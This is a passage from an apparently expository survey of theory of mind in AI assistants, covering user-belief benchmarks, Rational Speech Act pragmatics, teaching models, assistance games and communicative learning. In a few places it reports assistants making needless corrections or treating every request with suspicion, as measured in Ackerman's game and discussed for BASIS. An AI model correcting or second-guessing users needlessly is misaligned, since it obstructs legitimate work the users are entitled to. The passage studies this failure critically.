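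Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised its score on predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%, so a large part of the gap came from failing to use a belief it could already identify. The reminder helped much less with judgements, where scores rose to 34.0% for Llama and 17.6% for GPT-oss-20B. Giving a model the right beliefs isn't always enough. On another test, in which people's mental states change over five scenes, Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table of the correct states, and the best of the three still answered only 42% of the questions correctly.

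Those models are small. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested 28 models, including leading commercial ones, and ten people in a text game where the player has to act. Objects move between containers while characters enter and leave a room. One character, for example the player's teammate, will then have to say what is in a particular container, and a correct answer from the teammate earns the team a point. Before that, the player can give up half a point to tell the teammate the answer, or pass and lose nothing. Telling is worthwhile if the teammate has a false belief about what is in the container, but wastes half a point if the belief is already true.

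Ackerman ran follow-up checks on some of the more capable models without letting them write out any reasoning. They chose correctly in 64.3% of the trials that mixed true and false beliefs, where always choosing the same action would score 50%. In a separate check, models were asked what the teammate falsely believed, and they were right 99.7% of the time. Replacing the story with a list of what each player knew or believed raised correct choices to 97.4%.

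The models' typical mistake was to tell people things they already knew or weren't supposed to know. An assistant that did this would make needless corrections, as it would if it made thought tracing's errors about true beliefs.

When the models could reason in writing, the best of them came close to a perfect score. Written reasoning also helped them notice when their information might be out of date. Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at deciding when to ask the teammate for an update. The database assistant needs this ability too. If it looked for a backup last week, it needs to recognise that someone may have made one since.

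Capable models can act on another player's beliefs, at least in a game whose rules make those beliefs obviously relevant, but Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Sally-Anne* that even a strong model may need a prompt to consider them. Two copies of a model, each with an assigned profession, tried to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. When only one player knew the other's profession, the sensible choice was the word that suited the profession they both knew. Google's leading model Gemini 3.1 Pro made that choice almost every time, while most other models matched on it in about 20% to 30% of games. When neither player knew the other's profession, the sensible choice was a common word unrelated to either profession, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew.

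### Requests that rest on a mistake

Ordinary users don't add such a prompt. They make a request without stating the belief behind it, often because they don't realise the belief could be wrong. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 100 real conversations between programmers and coding agents. Annotators judged that the instructions were incomplete, incorrect or both in 47 of them. In 22 of the 47, the agent followed the instructions literally. In 16, it asked for clarification but stayed within the user's mistaken framing, much like asking "Are you sure?" about the database. It recognised the problem and acted on it in only 9. The sample included only conversations of more than eight turns, so it may overstate how common such problems are in coding work generally.

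Ruan and colleagues then built BASIS, a set of 390 test cases in which every request rests on a mistaken belief. The cases cover software, personal preferences, culture and education. In one example, a programmer gets a missing-module error in Python and asks the agent to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it changes nothing and the agent needs to switch environments instead.

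A language model wrote the cases from existing data sets, and each case specifies the following:

- the actual state of the task, $s^*$
- a profile of the user, $\mathcal{P}$, such as limited experience with Python environments
- what the user observed, $o$
- what the user believes, $b$
- what the user requests, $g$

The tested model receives only $o$, $g$ and the first 0, 5 or 10 turns of a simulated conversation. It must infer the belief and the profile and propose a solution. A judge model, Qwen3.8-27B, marks each answer against a yes-or-no checklist, and the score is the percentage of items it satisfies. The judge's marks matched human raters' marks 83% to 87% of the time, although the judge was also one of the models tested.

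With no earlier conversation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 24 points for its solutions when prompted only to help, 26 when given a general instruction to reason step by step, and 37 when told to infer the user's belief and profile and use them in the solution. Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern, averaging 20, 21 and 31. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each gained about 5 points from the prompt about the user, although Claude did worse on the preference cases.

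Solutions generally improved when Ruan and colleagues supplied the correct belief or profile and got worse when they supplied one from an unrelated case, so the content of the inference seems to matter. Part of the gain may still come from the scoring, because the checklist for solutions gives credit for identifying the root cause of the problem, and a model that has just described the user's mistake is more likely to mention that cause.

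Conversation history helped even more than the prompt. With ten turns of history, GPT-5.6-Sol's average rose from 37 to 68. But Ruan and colleagues compared prompts with and without the instruction about the user only when there was no history, so it isn't clear how much the instruction adds when there is.

They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 6,522 further examples. The model wrote down the user's belief and profile before giving its solution, and GRPO trained it with this reward:

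$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.25\,r_b + 0.25\,r_p + 0.4\,r_{\text{sol}}$$

The four terms reward the correct format, the inferred belief, the inferred profile and the solution. If each runs from 0 to 1, a well-formatted response with a perfect solution earns 0.5 if it gets the user's belief and profile entirely wrong, while a response that gets both exactly right but offers a useless solution earns 0.6. The reward gives a lot of weight to understanding the user, even when that doesn't improve the solution. The table gives the scores before and after training, with ten turns of conversation.

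| Domain | Belief | Profile | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 31.9 → 41.9 | 18.0 → 23.8 | 47.5 → 58.3 |
| Culture | 40.9 → 52.4 | 19.4 → 21.1 | 24.8 → 33.8 |
| Software | 41.3 → 49.4 | 22.1 → 28.8 | 25.7 → 33.7 |
| Education | 23.8 → 37.8 | 15.1 → 19.2 | 28.5 → 38.7 |

Solutions improved by 8 to 11 points with ten turns of history, and by 3 to 6 points with none. The model also improved on culture, although its training examples came from the other three domains, which suggests that it learned something it could apply more widely. In one software case, a developer blamed a failed database connection on incorrect certificate paths. The original model helped tidy up the paths, while the trained one found that the program wasn't passing on its security settings. Even so, the much larger Qwen3.8-27B scored between 58 and 72 on solutions with the same history but without this training.

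BASIS can't measure whether a model corrects people too often, because the user is mistaken in every case. A model that treated every request with suspicion could do well on it. Ackerman's game penalises needless corrections, and models that answered without written reasoning often made them.

### Conversations with people

Gong and colleagues tested whether methods for improving a model's theory of mind make its conversations better. They applied four methods to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024: the two prompts described above, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning. They couldn't apply reinforcement learning to GPT-4o, so they compared seven modified models with the two originals.

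None of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement on goal-oriented tasks. In these simulated conversations, a user needed help with school and college questions, writing code or editing a document. On the school and college questions, GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 83.2% without the methods and between 82.6% and 83.4% with them. Llama's fell slightly with every method, from 71.4% to between 69.6% and 71.0%. The only significant change in any subject was a 6.6-point drop in physics for Llama after supervised fine-tuning.

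The results for emotional support were better. Gong and colleagues used two data sets, MentalChat16K and Emotional-Support-Conversation (ESC), and scored responses on qualities such as listening, empathy, safety and ethics. Both original models scored about 7.4 overall. The table shows how each method changed the scores, with MentalChat16K before the slash and ESC after it. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

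| Model and method | Overall | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, foresee-and-reflect | +0.21* / +0.18* | +0.12* / +0.09* | +0.18* / +0.21* |
| GPT-4o, perspective-taking | +0.21* / +0.06* | +0.05 / +0.02 | +0.04 / +0.09 |
| GPT-4o, supervised fine-tuning | +0.03 / +0.11* | +0.02 / +0.09* | +0.23* / +0.14* |
| Llama, foresee-and-reflect | +0.02 / +0.05 | +0.02 / −0.07 | −0.13 / +0.14* |
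| Llama, perspective-taking | +0.12* / +0.08* | +0.20* / +0.05 | −0.05 / +0.16* |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | −0.01 / −0.06* | +0.16* / −0.11* | −0.27* / −0.16* |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | +0.01 / −0.06* | +0.08 / −0.12* | −0.35* / −0.40* |

GPT-4o improved a little with either prompt. Both kinds of training lowered Llama's ethics scores on both data sets and its safety scores on ESC. Training a small model on stories about who knows where an object is can apparently make it worse at supporting someone in distress.

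Gong and colleagues then recruited 100 people online to talk with the models about a problem that mattered to them, such as a job crisis or academic pressure. Each participant saw anonymous responses from either the GPT-4o or the Llama versions, ranked them, and continued the conversation from the one they liked best, for three rounds. Perspective-taking had the best average rank in both groups, but the differences were tiny. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 when people's rankings don't agree at all to 1 when they agree completely, was 0.015 for the GPT-4o versions and 0.004 for the Llama versions, and neither value was statistically significant. The participants may not have noticed any difference, or they may have wanted different things from the conversation, so their preferences cancelled out.

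The study is good evidence against judging an assistant by its score on story questions. Reinforcement learning raised Llama's accuracy on one set of stories from 61% to 81%, but the same model did no better on the goal-oriented tasks. The study is much weaker evidence against user modelling in general, partly because the other methods barely improved story scores, which left little improvement that could carry over to the tasks. On a version of Hi-ToM rewritten in the first person, GPT-4o scored 49.0% without these methods and at most 52.0% with them. On a similar version of ToMi, perspective-taking slightly lowered both models' accuracy.

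The training data was also poor. Gong and colleagues trained their models on ExploreToM and Hi-ToM, two of the datasets in which Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts. Gong's group adapted the stories to conversation by replacing the main character's name with "I", which produced questions like "In which room does I think that Liam will search". A model could learn to answer such questions without learning anything about the person it is talking to.

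The tasks also matter, because a correct answer to a maths question rarely depends on what the user believes, and the participants who wanted emotional support weren't asking for anything that rested on a factual mistake. BASIS focuses on such mistakes, and newer models did improve on it when the prompt directed them to the user's beliefs, but its users were simulated. An experiment closer to the database case would have real people give an assistant instructions, some of them based on a false belief. The researchers could then count the mistakes the assistant prevents and the needless corrections it makes.

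## Learning from a user who chooses messages to be understood

An instruction is an action, so an agent can apply inverse planning to it. But people also choose their words for how the listener will take them. Someone who has read every report could truthfully say "I've read some of the reports," but a listener will conclude that the speaker hasn't read them all, because a person who had would have said so. Pragmatic inference means interpreting a message partly by what the speaker could have said but didn't. The listener learns more this way than from the literal content alone, provided the speaker chose the words with the listener in mind.

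### The Rational Speech Act model

Frank and Goodman expressed this reasoning mathematically in 2012, in what became the Rational Speech Act model. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) builds the model in three layers.

A literal listener $L_0$ hears an utterance $u$ and rules out every state $s$ in which it is false. The term $[\![u]\!](s)$ is 1 if $u$ is true in $s$ and 0 otherwise:

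$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto [\![u]\!](s)\,P(s)$$

A speaker $S_1$ who knows the state prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to it, and that cost little effort $C(u)$ to produce:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

This is Boltzmann rationality again, with $\alpha$ in the role of $\beta$. Finally, a pragmatic listener $L_1$ applies Bayes' rule to the speaker:

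$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid s)\,P(s)$$

Suppose three objects are on a table: a blue sphere, a red sphere and a blue cone. The speaker means one of them and may say only "blue", "red", "sphere" or "cone". All three objects are equally likely, no word carries a penalty, and $\alpha$ is 1. The literal listener, on hearing "blue", assigns a probability of 0.5 each to the blue sphere and the blue cone.

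The speaker's choices are less even. To refer to the blue cone, the speaker says "cone" twice as often as "blue", because the literal listener would always pick the right object after hearing "cone" but only half the time after hearing "blue".

| Object meant | "blue" | "red" | "sphere" | "cone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sphere | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Red sphere | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Blue cone | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

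The pragmatic listener compares the entries in the "blue" column. The probability of the blue sphere is 1/2 divided by the sum of 1/2 and 1/3, which is 0.6. The cone is less likely, at 0.4, because a speaker who meant it had a better word available.

A more careful speaker makes the inference stronger. With $\alpha = 5$, the blue sphere's probability rises to 0.94. The listener's prior can also outweigh the inference. If the listener starts out thinking that the cone is twice as likely as either sphere, the cone is still the more likely meaning of "blue", with a probability of 0.57, compared with 0.67 under a literal reading.

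The speaker's formula rewards messages that are truthful, informative and economical. Scontras and colleagues relate it to the maxims of conversation of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers have these three qualities.

It's less clear that people listen this way. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, ran three online experiments with similar games. The pragmatic model fitted listeners' choices well, but no better than a model of a literal listener who also considered how likely each object was to come up. Speakers chose informative words, but listeners rarely made use of that. This is mildly encouraging for an agent interpreting a user's messages, since the speakers' word choices carried extra information that a listener could have used.

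How much to read into a word also depends on who said it. *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* reports that people interpret a child's or an adult's message differently depending on how well they think the speaker reasons.

### Teachers and learners who rely on each other

The Rational Speech Act recursion stops after three layers. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, instead define a teacher and a learner in terms of each other. The teacher knows the correct hypothesis $h$ and picks data $d$, such as an example, that would lead the learner to it. The learner interprets the data as the choice of such a teacher:

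$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto \big(P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)\big)^{\alpha}$$

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Each formula contains the other, so a solution is a fixed point, meaning a pair of strategies that stays the same when the teacher and learner both recompute. The pair works as a protocol, in that the teacher's way of choosing messages and the learner's way of reading them each make sense given the other.

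One way to find a fixed point is to start with a teacher who picks a true message at random, then apply the two formulas in turn. In the three-object example, the first learner gives the blue sphere a probability of 0.5 on hearing "blue", and the second gives it 0.6. The next two rounds give 0.64 and 0.65, and the probability converges to 2/3.

In another solution, "blue" always means the blue sphere and the speaker always says "cone" for the cone. This protocol would be better, but the recursion doesn't reach it from that starting point. Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that the equations generally have several solutions, and they select one by specifying how the teacher would choose data before reasoning about the learner.

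In a test of the theory, 73 students played a game about rectangles. Eighteen of them saw a rectangle on a screen and marked points to help someone else work out where it was. The theory predicts that they will mark opposite corners, because a learner who expects corners will draw the tightest rectangle around the points, which makes corners the best choice for the teacher. After adjustment for area, 87% of the points that students placed inside the rectangle were in its corners. Of the points they placed outside it, 97% were close to its edge.

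The students then had to infer rectangles from marked points. Those who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points in the corners. Students who had picked the points themselves, without knowing where the rectangle was, did not tend to do this. So people in this game drew stronger conclusions from examples they thought someone had chosen for them, although no teacher was present.

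In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 151 people made necklaces to teach patterns of beads. Their necklaces were simpler than chance would produce, and a model that favours examples with few alternative interpretations accounted for this. In a second experiment with 295 people, the simpler examples helped learners.

Machines can make use of how people choose examples when they teach. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied how people teach regular expressions, which are rules for matching text, by giving strings that do or don't match. The helpful examples came in clusters rather than as independent samples. Adding a model of teaching to an existing learning algorithm worked as a proof of concept.

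A teacher also needs an accurate model of the learner. *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré et al., 2023) describes artificial teachers that watched a simulated learner and inferred its goal and how far it could see. Each teacher then picked the demonstration that best balanced the learner's expected reward against the effort of showing it. Learners did better with these teachers than with ones that ignored differences between learners, and the advantage grew as the teacher's model of the learner became more accurate. Likewise, a user who misjudges what an agent can see will teach it badly.

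### Assistance games

Most users would rather get a job done than give a lesson. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this situation as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It consists of:

- the possible states of the world $S$, and the actions open to each player, $A_H$ and $A_R$
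- the rule $T$ for how the players' actions change the state
- the possible goals $\Theta$, and a reward $r(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$ that both players receive
- the starting probabilities $P_0$ of states and goals, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less

Only the human knows the goal $\theta$. The robot gets the same reward as the human, so it has a reason to find out what the human wants, and the human has a reason to reveal it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes the human acts as if alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting this way is suboptimal in an assistance game, since a slightly slower action that reveals the goal can lead to more total reward once the robot starts helping.

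The shared reward is a strong assumption when the robot has several users. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that people with different aims may deliberately mislead the robot about what they want. The researchers studied a version of the game in which people who mislead the robot must accept worse outcomes during the demonstration, which reduces their incentive to do so.

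### A human who teaches and a robot that expects it

Fisac and colleagues solved the game by combining it with the account of teaching by Shafto's group. Let $Q(s, b_R, a_H, a_R; \theta)$ be the best result the team can expect when the robot's belief about the goal is $b_R$. The human chooses by Boltzmann rationality, using this value:

$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s, b_R, a_R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,Q(s, b_R, a_H, a_R; \theta)\big)$$

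Because $Q$ depends on the robot's belief, an action scores well if it advances the task or if it corrects the robot's idea of the goal. The robot uses the same formula as its likelihood:

$$b_R'(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a_H \mid s, b_R, a_R; \theta)\,b_R(\theta)$$

The robot then takes the action with the highest expected value under its belief. $Q$ depends on how the robot will update its belief, and that update depends on $Q$, so Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task and find a fixed point at each step.

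In one test, set in a simulated kitchen, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes the goal is salad. On the second turn the human waits. A literal robot, which assumes the human acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, doesn't work out that the human wants soup. Given the same human actions, a pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach by now, and it switches to soup.

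With four recipes, the team's chance of cooking the right one was as follows:

| Simulated human | Human who ignores the robot's beliefs, literal robot | Human who teaches, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 24% | 29% |
| $\beta = 2.5$ | 38% | 70% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

There can be more than one solution. If a user presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object, the players could agree that the blue button means the red object, and neither would gain by being the only one to change. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on the obvious convention, but their method doesn't explain how. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) adds that their approach of always choosing the single best action doesn't guarantee a separate signal for every goal.

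No real people took part. Each column pairs a robot with the kind of human it expects, so the table doesn't show what happens when a robot expects a teacher but the person is cooking without trying to teach.

### When the user isn't teaching

Children who assume they are being taught can miss what the teacher leaves out. *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Goodman and colleagues, 2011) found that preschoolers who had been taught one function of a toy played almost exclusively with that function. Children explored more if they had seen an adult apparently discover the function by accident, or if their lesson was interrupted. When a teacher shows one function and stops, it's reasonable to conclude that there are no others, but this toy had more. The demonstration seems to matter more than the teacher's manner. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király,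 2025) found that teaching signals didn't restrict exploration when nobody demonstrated the toy.

An assistant can go wrong in the same way. After the delete command, the database assistant thought it about 53% likely that the user wanted to keep the records. Suppose it also assumes that users who want their records gone choose their words carefully and write "permanently delete" two times out of three. The absence of "permanently" then raises its estimate to about 77%. If in fact nobody writes "permanently", the word's absence is not evidence that the user wants to keep the records, and the estimate should have stayed at 53%.

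Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that this kind of mistake is worse than its opposite. Let $H_0$ be a human who simply pursues the goal and $R_0$ the literal robot that responds best to that human. Let $H_1$ be a human who teaches, doing at least as well with $R_0$ as $H_0$ would, and $R_1$ the pragmatic robot that responds best to $H_1$. If $U$ is the payoff they share, then:

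$$U(H_0, R_1) \le U(H_0, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_1)$$

Each step follows from the definitions. $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$, so replacing it with $R_1$ can't help. $H_1$ does at least as well as $H_0$ with the literal robot. $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$, so replacing it with $R_0$ can't help. So on any task, a literal robot paired with a teacher does at least as well as a pragmatic robot paired with a non-teacher.

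They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people walked across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which took away points. The robot had to infer from each path which colours were safe. One group was only trying to collect points, while the other knew that a learner would see their path and that the learner's points would add to their own bonus. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with the people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with the people who were. The pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one with the people who were teaching, but that difference was not significant.

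Part of the reason is that people vary. Even among people asked to teach, the model of teaching was the better fit for only 70%. In simulations, that much variation cut the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal robot, but it wasn't enough to explain the whole result. A model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour predicted people better, but giving it to the robot didn't help. This may be because, as Milli and Dragan show, a model can gain accuracy on actions that already make the goal clear and still be worse on ambiguous actions, where the robot needs it.

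### The case for expecting a teacher anyway

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. In its example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other, the mixed shape, needs one at the side and one on top.

 

Suppose the robot gives the two-at-the-side shape a prior probability $b$, and the human wants that shape and puts a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted the mixed shape would do this half the time, so its belief rises only to:

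$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ is below 1/3, the result is below 1/2, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the human starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side, which also produces the mixed shape, so the human cannot prevent it.

A pragmatic robot reasons that a person who wanted the mixed shape would have put the block on top, which would have left no doubt, so it takes a block at the side as a request for the other shape. The person can get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start.

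This doesn't refute Milli and Dragan, as some arithmetic on the same example shows. Let $b$ be 0.2, let users want the two shapes in that proportion, and let everyone act without errors. The teams then build the right shape this often:

| User | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | 80% | 100% |
| Doesn't teach | 80% | 60% |

The pragmatic robot drops to 60% because half of the non-teaching users who want the mixed shape start at the side, and it misreads them. Those users could learn to start on top, but the literal robot would keep failing however its users adapted. Which robot is better depends on whether users get the chance to learn, and the paper has no experiment with people to settle this.

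Another approach is to learn from data how people behave around an assistant, without assuming in advance whether they are trying to teach it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) does this in the building game Minecraft, where the assistant helps build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

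A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing because most of its early guesses lost points. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next action, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible moves.

Training also required a simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses, half the time alone and half with a human helper. Simulated humans that maximised reward, including one that approximated Boltzmann rationality, predicted these people's actions poorly and built much faster than they did. The simulated human that worked best for training combined imitation of the recordings with planning.

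With that simulated human, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate the human helper built about 3%. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They particularly liked how it handled corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two blocks, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

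Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants on a similar game, in which asking a clarifying question would be one of the possible moves. But the Minecraft players could see a transparent blueprint of the house they were supposed to build, an advantage many chat users lack. The database user has a goal but is mistaken about the situation, and can word the command very carefully and still ask for the wrong thing.

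## Communicative learning: teacher and student who model each other

In an assistance game, the user teaches and the agent learns. In the database example, each has to teach the other, because the user knows what the records are for and the assistant knows that there is no backup. Communicative learning is a formal framework that treats learning as an exchange between a teacher and a student, who model each other's minds and can swap roles. Yuan (2022) developed it in full in the dissertation *Communicative Learning*, and Yuan and Zhu (2023) gave a shorter version in an article with the same title. They wanted one framework to cover both existing kinds of machine learning and a student who considers why the teacher chose a particular example.

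### Six minds

The framework represents six "minds". The table shows what each one contains when the assistant is the teacher and has to tell the user about the backup.

| Mind | In the database situation |
|---|---|
| The truth | No backup exists |
| The teacher's mind | The assistant has searched and found no backup |
| The student's mind | The user believes there is a backup |
| The teacher's estimate of the student's mind | The user probably believes there is a backup |
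| The student's estimate of the teacher's mind | The assistant has checked and found the backup |
| The common mind | The user has asked for the database to be deleted |

Three of these rows correspond to M, UinM and MinU in the first section. Listing the truth separately allows for cases where the assistant is wrong, for example because its search missed a drive. The common mind holds what both parties know, know that the other knows, and so on without end.

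The teacher's mind, the student's mind and the two estimates each have four parts:

- the situation, including what the agent is attending to and what it plans or expects to happen next
- hypotheses about how the world works, or about the concept the teacher wants to get across
- a policy, which says how the agent acts in each situation
- a utility function, which says how much each outcome is worth to the agent

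The agents are usually uncertain about the situation and the hypotheses, so they hold probabilities for both. An estimate of another agent's mind is a set of probabilities about that agent's probabilities, which soon becomes too much to compute. Yuan therefore limits the nesting to a student who models the teacher's view of the student, and often replaces a distribution with its most likely value.

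A larger common mind makes teaching quicker. If both parties know what a dog looks like, the teacher can explain a wolf by listing the differences. Yuan and Zhu describe the aim of learning as turning distributed knowledge into common knowledge. Distributed knowledge is what the two would know if they pooled everything. For example, the user knows that the records matter, and the assistant knows that no copy exists. Neither alone knows that the deletion would be a serious loss, but they could work it out by combining what they know.

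### One round of teaching

The teacher knows the correct hypothesis $\theta^*$ and keeps a belief $b_s$ about the student's learning state $s$, which is how far the student has progressed. The student keeps a belief $b(\theta)$ about the correct hypothesis and a belief $b_{\hat s}$ about how far the teacher thinks the student has progressed. Each round has five steps.

1. The teacher picks a message $d$. A value function $Q$ rates how useful each message would be to this student, and the choice follows Boltzmann rationality:

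$$P(d) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,Q(\theta^*, b_s, d)\big)$$

2. The student reads the message, using a likelihood $\ell$ that estimates how a teacher with this view of the student would choose messages to teach $\theta$:

$$b'(\theta) \propto \ell(d \mid \theta, b_{\hat s})\,b(\theta)$$

The student also updates $b_{\hat s}$, since the teacher will now expect the message to have had some effect.

3. The student sends a reply $m$, such as a question or a prediction, chosen with a value function of the student's own.

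4. The teacher updates its estimate of the student. Here $\psi$ predicts how the message changes the student's state, and $\phi$ gives the chance of the reply from a student in each state:

$$b_s'(s) \propto \phi(m \mid s) \sum_{s'} \psi(s \mid s', d)\,b_s(s')$$

5. The student updates $b_{\hat s}$ again to account for what the reply revealed.

Suppose the assistant tells the user that there is no backup, and the user replies "Fine, delete it." In step 4, the assistant has to weigh whether the user understood the warning and wants the records gone, or skimmed it and still believes there is a backup. In step 5, the user assumes that the assistant now considers the matter settled.

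The student's likelihood $\ell$ is a guess about how the teacher chooses messages. Yuan acknowledges that this guess will generally differ from the teacher's real method, but expects learning to work when the guess is reasonable.

### Sorting learning methods into levels

Yuan sorts existing methods by how much the teacher and student model each other.

| Level | Teacher | Student | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
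| 0 | None, or one who doesn't model the student | Doesn't model a teacher | Passive learning, active learning, learning from demonstration |
| 1 | Chooses examples to suit the student | Treats the examples as random | Machine teaching |
| 2 | Chooses examples to suit the student | Knows that a helpful teacher chose them | Teacher-aware learning |

A simple task shows how much the source of the examples matters. The student must find a hidden threshold between 0 and 1. Numbers at or above the threshold are labeled 1, and the rest are labeled 0. The student guesses that the threshold is the smallest number it has seen labeled 1.

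In passive learning, the student receives random numbers with their labels. It needs about 3,000 of them to be 95% sure of mislabelling no more than one number in a thousand. In active learning, the student starts with the same 3,000 numbers without labels and needs only twelve labels, by asking for the label of the middle number, then of the middle number in the half that remains, and so on. In machine teaching, a teacher who knows how the student guesses sends the threshold with the label 1, and the student learns it exactly from that one example.

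The levels also apply to systems in earlier sections. Yuan puts the teaching demonstrations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at level 1, because the human chooses them to be informative but the robot learns from them as if they were ordinary behaviour. The pragmatic robot of Fisac and colleagues and the level-2 card-sorting learner of Callaghan and colleagues would both be at level 2.

Yuan and Zhu present all these methods as special cases of communicative learning. This is true but less informative than it seems, because the framework leaves its value functions and likelihoods open, and a designer can choose them to match almost any method. Passive learning leaves most of the framework's components empty. Other methods can fit awkwardly. In Yuan's version of one active-learning algorithm, the teacher sends a label with every example, and the student ignores the label unless it has decided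 to ask for it.

### Identifying a set with one message

The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most when no single example settles the question for a literal student. In Yuan's example, the teacher has one of four sets in mind and may only send numbers that belong to it:

- A = {1, 2, 3}
- B = {4, 5, 6}
- C = {4, 5}
- D = {1, 2, 4, 6}

Suppose the teacher means C. A student who receives random members of C can never rule out B, because B also contains 4 and 5. The student can only become more confident in C as more numbers arrive without a 6. If the four sets are initially equally likely, the student needs eight numbers to be 95% sure of C.

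A student who knows that the teacher is helpful can identify C from a single 5:

1. Only A contains 3, so a teacher who means A will send 3.
2. That frees 1 and 2 to stand for D, the only other set that contains them.
3. A teacher who means D will therefore send 1 or 2, which frees 6 to stand for B.
4. A teacher who means B will send 6, so 5 must mean C.

Teaching dimension measures how many examples a literal student needs. For a hypothesis $\theta$ in a collection $\Theta$, it is the size of the smallest set of labelled examples $d$ that fits $\theta$ and nothing else in the collection. The teaching dimension of the whole collection is that of its hardest member:

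$$TD(\theta, \Theta) = \min\{|d| : \text{only } \theta \text{ in } \Theta \text{ fits } d\}, \qquad TD(\Theta) = \max_{\theta \in \Theta} TD(\theta, \Theta)$$

The definition also allows negative examples, so a teacher could identify C by telling a literal student that 5 is in the set and 6 isn't. No single labelled example would identify C, and the teaching dimension of this collection is 2.

Recursive teaching dimension measures what a student needs when both sides reason as in the four steps above. Find the hypotheses that are easiest to teach, note how many examples they take, and remove them. Then do the same with what is left, until nothing remains:

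$$d_j = \min_{\theta \in \Theta_j} TD(\theta, \Theta_j), \qquad RTD(\Theta) = \max_j d_j$$

Here $\Theta_1$ is the full collection and each later $\Theta_j$ is what remains after the previous removal. The recursive teaching dimension of the four sets is 1.

The difference between the two measures can be much larger, as in this example adapted from Yuan and Zhu's *Supplementary data for Communicative Learning*. Suppose that at most one of 100 servers holds a backup, and the teacher can only say, one server at a time, whether it does. If a backup exists, one message naming its server is enough. If none exists, a literal student has to hear about all 100 servers, so the teaching dimension is 100. A teacher-aware student who hears "Server 12 has no backup" can conclude that there is no backup on any server, because a helpful teacher would have named the server that had one. In an earlier method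 by Balbach, the student uses the number of messages instead, and infers from a second message that there is no backup, since every other case takes only one.

Yuan and Zhu note that Balbach's shortcut works only if the teacher follows the scheme the student expects, and the same is true of the shorter one. An assistant that simply checks the servers one by one and reports each result might also begin with "Server 12 has no backup" when the backup is on server 13. A user who took that as a helpful teacher's complete answer would wrongly conclude that no backup exists.

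### Learning from the examples the teacher passed over

The parameters of a machine learning model can take infinitely many values, so a student can't work through them as it could with four sets. Yuan's method for this case, iterative teacher-aware learning, adds a single step of reasoning about the teacher. In each round the teacher picks one example $d$ from a small batch $D$, and the student can see at least some of the examples that the teacher passed over. The student then judges possible parameters $\theta$ by the product of two likelihoods:

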